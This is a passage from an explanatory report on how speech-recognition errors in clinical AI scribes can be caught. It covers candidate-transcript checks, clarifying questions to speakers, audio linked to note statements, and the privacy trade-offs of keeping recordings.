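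Asking one model the same question several times is a weaker check, because it can give the same wrong answer each time. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* reports that when the audio didn't answer a question, the model confidently made up answers that varied too little to reveal the error.

Recognizers can also pass on several possible transcripts. If the list contains both "I see" and "I don't see", the disagreement shows a language model or a reviewer that the negation is in doubt. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian, a model received five candidates for each sentence. The word error rate was 14.7% when the model had to choose one and 13.8% when it could write its own version after seeing three examples. Choosing was slightly less accurate, but it can't introduce a sentence that isn't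 among the recognizer's candidates.

The method in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* ranks candidate transcripts by how well they fit the audio. It reduced invented text in four speech recognizers and largely preserved their accuracy on ordinary recordings. It can't recover a word such as "don't" if every candidate omits it.

### Asking the speaker

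A live system can ask about a doubtful word if it can detect when to ask. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors on a recognizer's internal signals. One detector looks for audio that seems to contain speech but produced no words, so unlike a confidence score, it can flag a deletion. It found 20% to 63% of the missing words, depending on how the researchers had distorted the audio. It did best when part of the signal was missing and worst with echo and noise.

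Other detectors look for wrong words and try to identify the cause. If the sound was poor, a language model prompts the speaker to repeat the sentence or move somewhere quieter. If the sound was clear but the word was unfamiliar, the model prompts the speaker to explain or spell it. The reply goes through the same checks, for up to three rounds.

On noisy recordings of financial calls, the questions reduced the word error rate from 17.6% to 12.1%. On clean recordings of newspaper text read aloud, they did no better than a single automatic correction, so they seem most worthwhile when the audio is poor. For two sets of spoken requests, Peng and colleagues also had a language model score the final answers out of 100.

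| Input to the language model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| Transcript of distorted speech | 75.3 | 69.1 |
| Transcript after clarification | 82.7 | 82.5 |

This is some of the best end-to-end evidence for any remedy, but a language model, not a person, played the user, and a clear synthetic voice spoke its replies. In a test of Indian-accented English, the improvement in word error rate shrank by about a third when the replies were in the original speakers' accents. The study also doesn't measure how many questions people would tolerate.

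Frequent interruptions would be intrusive in a consultation, so a scribe could save its questions for the end. It could ask the doctor, "Did the patient deny having a circular rash?" while the patient is still in the room, though this design would need to be tested separately.

### Keeping the source within reach

Keeping every version of the text takes little storage. If a corrector changes the recognizer's "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin", a reviewer who can see both versions has a reason to check the recording. Saved text wouldn't reveal a word that the recognizer had already lost, so the reviewer needs the audio to find it.

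Software can use word timestamps to link each statement in a note to the audio. The editor Kuhn and colleagues built for their experiment stored a timestamp and a confidence score for every word, along with any changes the user made. A scribe could attach a transcript quotation to each statement, as the filter that Jiang and colleagues tested does, and use the timestamps to play the matching audio.

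The clip should start a little before the quotation and end a little after it. If the recognizer turns "No rash" into "rash", a clip that starts at "rash" will seem to confirm the error, but starting a couple of seconds earlier would let the reviewer hear the "No".

Linked audio lets reviewers quickly check a statement they find suspicious, but they often don't suspect errors, and an allergy left out of the note has no link to follow. The best evidence for linked audio is indirect. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the transcriptionists, who could replay the dictation, removed most of the clinically significant errors. Busy doctors using linked audio would probably catch fewer.

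The main drawback of keeping the recording is the risk to privacy. It contains the patient's voice and everything said in the room, including remarks about relatives and other matters that don't belong in the record. Deleting the audio after sign-off, as NHS England allows, protects the patient from a leak but removes the evidence someone could use to correct the note.

A clinic could keep the audio for a fixed period, long enough for the patient to read the note and dispute it. It could also keep only the clips that support high-stakes statements in the note, such as those about drugs and allergies. That would store much less private speech, but if the note omitted an allergy, the clinic would probably have deleted the clip that mentioned it.

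Privacy can also limit the choice of model. *DASHA* recommends cascades when data can't leave the premises, because a clinic can run every part on its own computers with openly available models. In that study, the best open model in a cascade scored 29.0 for extracting medical conditions, about six points below the best commercial language model given the same transcripts.
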